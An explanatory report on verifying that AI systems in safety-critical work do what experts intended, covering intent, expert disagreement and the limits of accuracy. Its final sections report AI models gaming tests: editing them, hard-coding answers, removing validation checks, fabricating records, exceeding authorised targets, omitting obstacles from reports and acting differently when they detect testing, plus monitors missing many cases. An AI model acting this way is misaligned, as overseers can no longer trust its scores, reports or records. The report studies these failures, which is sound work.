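# Can It Be Verified That an AI System Does What a Human Expert Intended? Evidence from Safety-Critical Work

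## What is compared when an expert's intent is checked against a machine's action?

Hospitals, air traffic control centres, electricity control rooms and armed forces use or are testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recommend actions and sometimes carry them out. A qualified person usually stays responsible for the result, and a wrong action can kill people or wreck equipment. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and verifying alignment means producing evidence that a particular system does so. The first difficulty is deciding what to compare, because an expert's intent is a wish about the state of the world, only part of which the expert voices, while a machine's action is a physical event, such as a circuit breaker opening.

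In an invented example, an operator in a grid control room sees a transmission line approaching its thermal limit, the load above which it overheats. The operator wants to keep the line below that limit and the city hospital supplied, but types only a request to take 20 megawatts off the line within ten minutes. The AI system opens the breaker on the feeder, the local line that supplies the hospital and the streets around it. Four minutes later the transmission line carries 20 megawatts less, as requested, but the hospital has lost its supply.

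### The chain from intent to outcome

The intended outcome is what the responsible expert wants to happen, including limits too obvious to mention. The instruction is what the expert tells the system. The specification is a written, checkable statement of what the system must and must not do. The system then chooses an action. The executed action is what the system does to the world, not what it recommends, plans or reports. The actual outcome is whatever follows, and a failure can occur at any step between the intended outcome and the actual one.

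| Link | What can fail | How it would look in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome to instruction | The expert leaves out something that seemed obvious | The operator does not mention the hospital |
| Instruction to specification | The written rules omit or misstate a requirement | No rule lists the hospital as a protected load |
| Specification to choice | The system picks an action that breaks the rules | A rule protects the hospital, and the system selects its feeder anyway |
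| Choice to executed action | Equipment or software does something other than what the system selected | The system selects a factory's feeder, but a mislabelled breaker cuts off the hospital |
| Executed action to actual outcome | The world responds in a way nobody predicted | Solar panels were already meeting part of the feeder's demand, so the line sheds only 12 megawatts |

In the case as described, the first two links failed and the rest worked. The system could have repaired the omission by asking. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) makes it a condition of a well-specified objective that the system draws out what the user left unsaid instead of assuming it. Ten minutes is enough time for one question about the hospital, though perhaps not for a dozen about other matters.

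Real grids have failed at the same links with no AI involved. On 9 August 2019 a lightning strike in Britain preceded the loss of at least 2,000 megawatts of generation. The grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply, dropped from its normal 50 hertz to 48.8. Automatic relays then cut off more than a million customers, including two hospitals, to save the rest of the system. According to E3C's *GB Power Disruption 9 August 2019*, the final report of the government and industry committee on energy emergencies, the scheme worked "broadly as expected". The relays acted as specified, but the specification had a gap, because the Grid Code that governs the scheme did not require network companies to protect hospitals or any other essential service.

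The later steps also fell short. The relays should have disconnected about 5% of national demand, but network companies reported 4%. E3C offered several possible reasons, including that the 5% figure assumes a cold winter peak and this was August. Disconnecting districts also disconnected the small generators inside them. *GB Power System* (2019), the interim report, estimates that this removed about 600 megawatts of generation. The net relief to the grid was only 350 megawatts.

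In February 2021, as power stations in Texas failed in extreme cold, human experts had to decide what to do. At one point, according to NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*, operators had nine minutes to prevent a further 17,000 megawatts of generation from tripping, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. They ordered customers disconnected, up to 20,000 megawatts at the worst point. Staff of the federal energy regulator judged this the correct decision in *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (FERC, 2021). But most of the gas production and processing sites they surveyed were not on the lists of critical loads, so the disconnections cut power to some of them. Gas output fell further, and many of the power stations needed gas for fuel. Nobody knows how much of the fall the disconnections caused, because storm damage was cutting off gas sites at the same time. The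 FERC staff recommended, among other things, identifying critical gas sites in advance and exempting them from disconnection, which in effect amends the specification.

Both episodes also show why the outcome alone is a poor test. The two British hospitals kept running because their backup generators started. The disconnection scheme did nothing to protect them, yet a judge who looked only at patient harm would have passed it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident while a misaligned one happens to cause none. "Intention" can also mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies which of these counts before the action, almost any bad result can be called unintended afterwards. Großmann compares this with negligence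 law, which judges an act by what a person could have known at the time.

So the comparison has to run from an intended outcome, recorded beforehand, to the executed action and its foreseeable effects. In the grid case the record would read "line below its limit, hospital supplied", and the action fails against it whether or not the hospital's generators start. (Experts may disagree about what belongs in such a record, which is a separate problem.)

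### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

Engineers call the checks along this chain verification and validation. Verification is showing that a system meets its specification. Validation is showing that the specification, and the system built to it, meet the real need. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, take the distinction from a software engineering standard of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and describe validation as a human-centred process of value alignment. They note that some engineers do not treat the two as separate activities. They also explain that one behaviour that satisfies a specification but violates the user's intent is enough to show that the specification is invalid. Cutting the hospital's feeder is such a behaviour, so the invented system passes verification but fails validation.

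Much of the danger is on the validation side. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as saying that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". That is a strong claim, and Leveson was writing about conventional software, where engineers write the rules that the program follows. A system that learns its behaviour from data can also go wrong when choosing what to do.

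A policy is the rule, written or learned, that a system uses to choose an action in each situation. A reward function assigns each situation a number for how good it is, and designers use it to represent an objective. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. If the grid system loses one point for every minute the line is over its limit, and nothing else affects the score, cutting off the hospital scores the same as cutting off a warehouse. Task accuracy is the share of test cases in which a system's answer matches a recorded correct answer. It depends on what the recorded answers cover, so a system can score high and still cut off the hospital.

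A recent grid experiment shows how far verification reaches. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, built a gate between an AI agent and the grid's controls. A language model can produce a correctly formatted command to disconnect load while missing its effect on critical services, so the gate simulates each command before releasing it. In symbols, with x the current state of the grid, a the proposed action, f(x, a) the predicted next state and S the set of states that satisfy the written limits, the rule is:

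G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f(x, a) lies in S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0.

Only commands with G = 1 go through. The limits in S cover line loads, generator output, islanding (a part of the network becoming cut off) and how much load the agent may disconnect, with a separate limit for critical load. Rafy proves that no released command leads outside S, assuming that every command passes through the gate, the equipment executes only released commands, and the simulation predicts the next state exactly. The first two assumptions cover the link from choice to executed action, and the third covers the link from action to outcome. The proof takes S as given, so it does not cover the links from intent to specification. The gate can block the cut if the hospital is on the list of critical loads, but if somebody forgot to list it, the gate can release the cut and the proof still holds.

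Rafy tested the gate with a random source of commands, instead of a real language model, and set it to propose unsafe actions most of the time. In 500 trials simulating an attack, it proposed 421 unsafe actions, and the gate released none. The gate checked the actions against the same model of the grid that was used to label them unsafe, so this result shows only that the gate worked as programmed. The gate accepted 5.63% of unsafe actions when load measurements were off by up to 20%, and 30.09% when the lines' true ratings were 20% below those in the model.

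### Safety-critical and operational work

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) calls a system safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. Examples include power grid control, train braking, aircraft collision avoidance, radiation therapy machines and missile guidance. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. The risk in commercial jet aviation is very low. According to the report, at the 2022 rate a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

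An "operational" system takes part in running a live service, unlike one used in a planning study or a laboratory benchmark. The related term "operational technology" refers to the equipment and software that run physical processes, including those behind essential public services. Security agencies from seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, used this term in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance lists risks of adding AI to operational technology, including process models that drift over time and actions that bypass safety procedures.

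During live operation, checks also have a time limit. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes decisions from the work of grid, railway and air traffic operators. Each grid decision has a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. After an overload alarm, the deadline is when the line has heated and expanded so much that protection equipment disconnects it. If switching takes two of the invented operator's ten minutes, any check of the AI system's choice has to finish within eight.

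Railway dispatchers face similar pressure when a train is late or a track fails. They change a train's speed, route or platform, sometimes within minutes, and one local change can spread delays across the network. Air traffic supervisors split and merge sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers manage, when storms, military activity or staff sickness reduce capacity. Mussi and colleagues describe several possible levels of automation for managing sectors, including "management by consent", where the AI system acts only with human approval, and full automation, where it acts alone and people can only revise the result afterwards.

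### What "verified alignment" could mean

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda agreed by scientists from several countries, starts from a common definition of alignment that covers an AI system's goals, values and behaviour. Scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have, so the agenda narrows the definition to the simpler one used in much current research, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The 2026 edition keeps that wording. This definition suits safety-critical work, where people can observe a breaker opening but not a machine's values, though it leaves the difficult term, "intended", undefined.

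The same agenda describes assurance as the broader process of determining whether a system performs as expected. On this account, assurance requires specification, validation, design and implementation as well as verification, so a perfect verification result is not enough by itself.

"Verified alignment" has no settled definition. It could mean a proof, a tested claim with an error bound, or confirmation of each action, and these support very different levels of trust.

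A proof establishes that a system's behaviour satisfies a stated property in every case the proof covers. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the word in this sense and argues that no universal procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive general AI infallibly, completely and tractably. Großmann collects related results showing that, even for common kinds of neural network, checking simple properties can become computationally intractable as the network grows. These worst-case results about general procedures do not rule out proofs about restricted systems such as the grid gate.

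A tested claim gives a measured failure rate for stated conditions, with a margin of error. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) partly fits this category because it studies how a person can check a robot's values with a few well-chosen queries, exactly in some settings and approximately in others. For defence systems, *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) defines alignment as consistency with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set, and suggests a pass mark such as no violation of certain constraints in extensive testing. A result of no violations still needs a margin of error. For example, the grid gate had no unsafe releases in 500 trials, which gives a 95% interval from zero to 0.76%, so the data cannot exclude a true rate of about one in 130, even under the test's favourable conditions.

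For safety-critical work, the most useful sense of verification is a tested claim that executed actions serve the intended outcome under stated conditions and with stated error rates, provided the test covers the whole chain from intent to outcome. A proof or a record of confirmed actions can supply part of the evidence, but neither gives a failure rate for the hospital unless someone has first written down that the hospital matters.

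When each action is confirmed separately, a person or another program approves or rejects it before it happens, and no general claim is made about the system. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), a design for grid control rooms, requires explicit operator approval before the software uses any tool that can change the state of the system. An inadequate check can still let a harmful action through. *OperAItor* (2026) observes that in chemical plants, a command can name a real controller, stay within its permitted range and pass the interface's checks while still making the process worse. Similarly, the invented operator could approve a prompt reading "open feeder 14, relieves 20 MW", but would refuse the same action if the prompt added that feeder 14 supplies the hospital.

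## What counts as the expert's intent when experts disagree?

Suppose the invented grid operator approves the prompt "open feeder 14" and learns only afterwards that feeder 14 supplied the hospital. The operator meant to open the feeder but not to cut off the hospital, although the same breaker movement did both. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that actions are intentional only "under a description". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) illustrates this with Oedipus, who could strike a man on purpose and, with the same blow, strike his father without meaning to. A log entry showing that the operator approved the action therefore does not settle what the operator intended.

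### Four meanings of "intent"

In the grid case, the literal instruction was to take 20 megawatts off the line within ten minutes. Cutting the hospital's feeder satisfies that instruction but not what the operator meant, which included keeping the hospital supplied. A narrower test is whether the system makes the choice the operator would have made. If the operator would have cut off a cold store, a system that cuts off a factory fails this test, although the line is safe and the hospital has power. On reflection, the operator might endorse a different choice. After learning that the cold store holds the region's vaccines, for example, the operator might prefer to cut off the factory.

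Gabriel (2020) draws similar distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* and finds a weakness in each candidate. A system that follows instructions may take them too literally. In a boat-racing game, for example, an AI agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following expressed intentions, meaning what the person really intends by the words, is better but requires a grasp of the language and institutions that give an instruction its implied meaning. Intentions can also be misinformed or harmful. And they are often incomplete, because people make partial plans and fill them in as they go, so a fast-acting system may face a decision before anyone has formed an intention about it.

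Gabriel's "revealed preferences" are those that a person's behaviour shows, and they correspond roughly to the choice the expert would have made. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so observation alone does not identify the objective. Behaviour also reveals little about rare situations such as emergencies. This is a serious defect in a control room, where an operator may have disconnected customers only a few times in a career. "Informed preferences", what the person would want if rational and fully informed, come close to what the expert would endorse on reflection, but nobody can observe them directly. Gabriel also considers a person's objective interests and moral values, and favours principles that combine several of these aims.

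For checking one system in one job, what the expert meant is the most workable of the four. The expert can record it before the action, and it leaves the system free to choose among acceptable means. It does not guarantee a good result. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. (An expert who has the right goal and the wrong means raises a separate problem.)

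### Is the action wrong, or the record?

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) compares a shopper who buys from a list with a detective who follows the shopper and lists what goes into the basket. If the basket differs from the shopper's list, the shopper has to change the basket, but if it differs from the detective's list, the detective has to change the list. Anscombe calls the shopper's error a mistake in performance and the detective's a mistake in judgement. Frost (2012) notes that philosophers usually explain this contrast by "direction of fit", meaning which of the two things is supposed to match the other.

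A statement of what the operator wants, written before the event, sets a standard for the system's actions. If it includes keeping power on at the hospital and the system cuts the hospital off, the action is wrong. A log of what operators did in past emergencies is a record of events, so if it has the wrong feeder, somebody should correct the log.

Engineers who train a system on such logs treat a record of what people did as an instruction for what the system should do. The system is then trained to reproduce an operator's slip or a clerk's typing error. Comparing the system with the log will not expose the problem, because the two agree. An instruction can also be wrong because it leaves something out, as the operator's typed request did. Correcting the system's behaviour without correcting the request would leave the next system with the same gap.

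### Why experts leave so much out

Experts find it hard to write a complete list because they use much of their knowledge without being able to state it readily. Medical experts explaining a procedure to novices typically omit about 70% of the critical decisions, according to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*. Cognitive task analysis is a family of structured interviews that take an expert through each decision in a task. To measure what experts omit, researchers in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the neck, then interviewed them about it. In an assessment of surgical teaching that the neonatal article cites, this kind of prompting led experts to describe 22% more steps on average. The two percentages can't be compared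 directly because one counts decisions and the other counts steps, but prompting probably recovers only part of what experts omit.

Other limits go unstated because the wording seems to include them already. In the University of York's *The importance of intent*, Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory gives the example of thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft after landing and should be available only "on the ground". Engineers might install a switch on each main undercarriage leg and require both to register the aircraft's weight. But a switch can break, so they might also accept one switch plus a spinning wheel. In a crosswind, however, an aircraft can land with its weight on one leg, and on a wet runway that leg's wheel may slide instead of spinning, so the rule fails to recognise that the aircraft is on the ground.

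In conventional software, engineers have to break the requirement down before they can program it, which gives them a chance to find these cases. In machine learning, the intent is expressed through the training examples, and nobody may have written it down. If those examples include only calm, dry landings, they don't show what the designers wanted in a crosswind. Ashmore therefore recommends listing the important cases and asking how the training data represent them and how the checks address them. For some equipment failures, though, collecting examples would be difficult or unethical.

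Intent also has to guide action when the situation changes. *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (Shattuck, Military Review, 2000) reports an experiment with four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander wrote orders that included a statement of intent, and four company commanders in each battalion planned from them. The company commanders then faced two surprises on paper. In one, the company could not complete its task, and in the other, it finished easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said what response he expected and later judged his subordinates' responses.

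The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses as matching their intent. Three of the 17 matched by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the situation. Another three differed substantially from the expected decision, but the battalion commander accepted them because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 of the 32 responses matched, or 34%. The last three should count if intent means the goal the commander had in mind, but not if it means the choice the commander would have made. With only 16 subordinates, the exact percentage deserves little weight. Still, these officers had shared training and a written statement of intent, and Shattuck found no sign that longer service under the same commander helped.

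Longer statements may not help either. Shattuck describes a brigade commander whose long written statement was mostly instructions about method. When a subordinate asked for clarification, the commander explained in a couple of sentences which task mattered and why. Shattuck writes that this answer was arguably the clearer statement of intent.

### How much experts disagree

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different experts judge the same case. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two experts agree, but it can look impressive merely because both experts say yes to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes, then:

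κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse. Suppose two experts each approve 90 of 100 proposed actions and agree on 86 of them:

| | Expert B approves | Expert B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A approves | 83 | 7 |
| Expert A rejects | 7 | 3 |

Suppose two experts each approved 90 of the same 100 actions and agreed on 86. By chance, both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the actions and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 82%. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Of the 17 actions that at least one expert rejected, both rejected only three. If the rejected actions are the dangerous ones, the experts disagree about most of them.

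Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the answers are, which is a known weakness. Two experts who each approve half the actions and also agree on 86% get a kappa of 0.72. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* reports another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, alongside raw agreement because the ratings may be skewed. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.83 for the table above. Anyone reporting a single coefficient should therefore also publish the table.

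In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when AI systems learn from different experts. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow had each graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using six variables such as heart rate and drug doses. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades, then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, half from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour and half from patients who died there within the hour.

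The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters, was 0.267 for the patients who died, 0.174 for those who went home or to an ordinary ward, and 0.383 on the original Glasgow data.

The Bern figures measure agreement between models trained on individual consultants' grades, not between the consultants themselves. Part of the disagreement comes from the training, because 60 records is very little to learn from and some models reproduced their own consultant's grades poorly. But even two models that had learned their consultants' grades relatively well had a kappa of only 0.27 with each other. One of those consultants had graded two of the 60 records C, and the other had graded 22 of them C. The model a hospital bought would therefore determine which doctor's idea of a sick patient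 it used.

A larger and newer body of evidence comes from HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. They said yes 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%, and kappa works out at roughly 0.36. (This is approximate, because some cases had more than two judges.)

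Borgohain and Mariathas also found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Supplying the missing facts would therefore settle some disputes, just as one question about the hospital could have clarified the grid operator's instruction. But it would settle only some, because missing information explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians also explained little, since the physician's identity accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in judgements.

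*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports low agreement among three psychiatrists who rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight factors. The psychiatrists had first spent 90 minutes practising with a shared scoring guide. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about replies on attention disorders.

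Much of this disagreement was consistent. One psychiatrist gave high marks for professional boundaries only if the reply explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional, so 332 of the 360 replies got a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2, and their average of 3 represents neither view. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different outlooks, which may be why individual standards mattered much more than in HealthBench, where physicians gave yes-or-no answers to narrower criteria.

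Jafari and colleagues call the dispute over boundaries irreducible, which seems too strong as a claim about scoring. An authority could decide whether a reply must state that it comes from an AI, and all three psychiatrists could then apply that rule. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians who used a structured scoring guide and had regular check-ins reached a reliability of 0.77 when rating how chatbots handled suicide risk. But when two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for 63 of 229 disagreements.

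Experts can agree even more closely when they compare an AI's output with a decision that has already been made. In *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, five experts compared AI treatment advice with a hospital tumour board's recorded decisions, and their intraclass correlation was 0.929. Judging whether two recommendations match is easier than judging which treatment is best. The experts' agreement shows that the comparison is repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the board was right.

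### Ways of settling disagreement

A majority vote relies on experts aiming at the same answer and making largely independent errors, which tend to cancel out. If the experts have different aims, the vote only shows which aim is more common on the panel. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, 228 anaesthetists graded the health of 20 imaginary patients, and the researchers treated the most common grade as the consensus. For seven patients, fewer than 55% of the anaesthetists chose that grade. A system marked wrong on those patients can still agree with a large minority of the profession.

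The result can also depend on whether the experts vote on an action or on the conditions for it. Suppose three grid operators agree to disconnect customers if and only if a line is about to overload and no generator can relieve it. One operator believes both conditions hold, another believes only that the line will overload, and the third believes only that no generator can relieve it. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass two to one and customers lose power, but if they vote on whether to disconnect customers, they decide against it two to one.

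Sylolypavan and colleagues tested majority voting on their 11 consultants. A model trained on the majority's grades scored 0.254, on a scale from 0 to 1, at identifying which Bern patients were discharged alive and which died. When the vote included only consultants whose grades were easy for a model to learn, the score rose to 0.438. Choosing experts this way is risky, however, because a consultant who consistently applies a simple rule is easy to learn from even if the rule is wrong.

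In adjudication, disputed cases are settled by a senior expert or by discussion. Using a senior expert assumes that this person is more reliable, while using discussion assumes that people change their minds because of reasons and not rank. Sylolypavan and colleagues doubt that intensive care has such a "super expert", but their test was indirect. They did not know who was senior, so they checked whether the models that best reproduced their own consultant's grades also did best in Bern. The correlation was 0.51, which with 11 models is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. Surgical researchers often avoid relying on seniority. Of seven studies in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* that described how they drew out experts' knowledge, three used a modified Delphi process, in which experts typically revise their answers over several rounds after seeing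 the group's.

Whichever method a hospital or control room uses, the experts should record their answers before they see the AI system's. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* found that doctors' treatment decisions agreed more closely with one another when they had AI assistance. The assistance may have improved their judgement, or it may have drawn them towards the same suggestion. In the second case, testing the system against a reference standard built from assisted decisions would partly compare the system with itself.

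Naming one responsible expert as the standard assumes that the expert has authority, not that they are more accurate than the others. In Shattuck's experiment, each battalion commander was the standard for that battalion. This approach most directly fits the question of whether a system did what its responsible expert intended, and it avoids using an average that no expert believes in. But it carries over that expert's errors and inconsistencies, and a system that satisfies one operator may not satisfy the next.

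Experts need to agree on less when they only have to define a range of acceptable actions. They can disagree about whether to cut off the factory or the cold store, provided they agree that the hospital must not be cut off. Shattuck similarly recommends that commanders set limits and leave subordinates free to act within them. Deciding whose limits count is difficult. If every expert must approve an action, there may be no acceptable actions left in a real emergency. If one expert's approval is enough, the range will include actions that others consider dangerous, like the chatbot replies that one clinician called best practice and another called harmful.

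For operational work, it is sensible for a panel to set the limits in advance and for the named expert on duty to choose the goal within them. The limits then stay the same when the shift changes. Without them, cutting off the cold store could count as aligned before a shift change and misaligned after it, only because a different operator was on duty.

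## Why does high task accuracy not show that a system does what the expert meant?

The obvious way to test an AI system is to measure its task accuracy, which is how often its answers match the ones experts have recorded for a set of cases (the reference standard). Accuracy is easy to measure and to compare between systems. A low score is usually a good reason not to put a system in charge of anything, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the system does what the experts want.

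### Averages hide where the errors fall

Suppose the invented grid system makes 1,000 decisions in a test and agrees with the experts on 990 of them, and all ten disagreements occur in the 20 emergencies.

| Type of decision | Decisions | Agreements | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 980 | 980 | 100% |
| Emergency | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |

Overall accuracy weights each type of decision by how often it occurs. If 980 of 1,000 decisions are routine and 20 are emergencies, a system that gets every routine decision right but only half the emergencies scores 99% (0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 50%). It would still score 98% if it got every emergency wrong. A second system that handled all 20 emergencies correctly but made 30 harmless routine errors would score 97%, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose the more dangerous system.

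Severity weights correct this ranking. If each emergency counts 100 times as much as a routine decision, the grid system's score falls to 66% and the rival's rises to 99%. At ten times as much, the scores are 92% and 97%. The rival scores higher either way, but whoever sets the weights strongly influences whether the grid system looks alarming or respectable. The rate for emergencies is also uncertain, because with only 20 cases its 95% interval runs from about 27% to 73%.

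Real test results can be just as uneven. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, cheated on tasks in a range of simulated environments. The average was about 10%, but the rate was close to zero in almost every environment, and only two produced a substantial number of cases. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but they show that an average can be a poor guide for a buyer whose workplace resembles one of those two environments.

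### The recorded answer leaves out part of the job

Even a perfect score in every category shows only that the system matched the recorded answers. Those answers can fall short of what the expert meant, and the best measurements of how far come from software, where automated tests and human experts can judge the same work. These experts are maintainers, who decide which changes go into a shared software project.

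METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the project developers' own tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then examined 15 of its submissions by hand, four of which had passed the tests, and found none that the projects could accept unchanged. Of those four, one did not do the main job correctly, three had documentation problems, and all lacked adequate tests of their own. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed.

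The researchers were judging by other people's standards, so METR (2026) repeated the exercise with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

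METR treated that 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 points below the automated ones. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from untidy code to changes that broke something else or failed to fix the original problem.

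Automated tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so a different solution that works equally well can fail. This seems to have mattered little in METR's sample, where a small check of failed work found that the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one of 27 problems.

The same mechanism applies in safety-critical work, where a score can also fail to account for the hospital's supply. But there is no reason to expect the same 24 points in an intensive care unit, because that figure comes from one set of coding problems and from models released in 2024 and 2025. Many of the maintainers' objections were also about style, and style problems don't cause injuries.

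In other ways, the software comparison understates the risk. A maintainer sees a faulty change before it takes effect, whereas a breaker that opens on the wrong feeder cuts people off immediately. METR also warns against treating the result as a limit on the models' abilities, because the models had one attempt and human developers can revise their work after feedback, but an emergency may not allow anyone a second attempt.

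### High scores that defeat the purpose

Emory University's *Expert Perspective* tells an anecdote about researchers who asked an AI system to design a railway network with the lowest possible risk of collisions. Its solution was to stop all the trains. Researchers use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" for cases where a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The boat-racing agent that circled for points is another example.

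Reward hacking makes an incomplete reference standard more dangerous. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so if a shortcut scores as well as doing the intended task and is easier to find, training can favour the shortcut. An accuracy test then scores both the same, just as many different objectives can fit the same behaviour.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated passing the tests from following the written task. They took existing coding problems and altered the automated tests to contradict the written task. In one problem, the correct answer for a certain input was 2, but the altered test required 3. They told each model to follow the written task, to stop if the tests were flawed and not to edit them. A solution that followed the written task would therefore fail the altered tests, so every pass violated the instructions.

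GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered problems from large software projects but only 2.9% of those from short, self-contained exercises. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the answer the test required, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. Zhong and colleagues call all of this cheating, a term that describes the result and need not imply a motive.

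Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short exercises with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger projects. Letting the model stop and flag the problem for a person lowered that 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. A grid system might similarly do better if it could ask about the hospital and did not always have to produce an answer.

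Those were 2025 models, and some of their successors do far better. In late 2026, Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI also tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards of its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

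So reward hacking is not a fixed property of AI systems, and a buyer can reasonably prefer a model with a low rate. But measured rates include only the cases that are detected. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. On the large software projects in ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the violations.

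Adversarial searches also still find serious misbehavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that its auditing agents, AI systems that look for ways to make a model misbehave, found some models removing validation checks that blocked their progress and others fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI gives no rates for these behaviors. In a control room, a fabricated record could raise the system's measured accuracy, because the score often comes from the same records.

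### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Any software system can also behave well throughout a test and badly in real use because the conditions differ. Rafy's grid gate, for instance, let unsafe commands through when the real lines could carry less than the lines in its model.

Language models add a complication because they sometimes recognise that they are being tested and act differently as a result. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised tests. Passages from OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in the blogger thezvi's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, show that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests, although GPT-6.2 Astra more often left known obstacles out of its reports.

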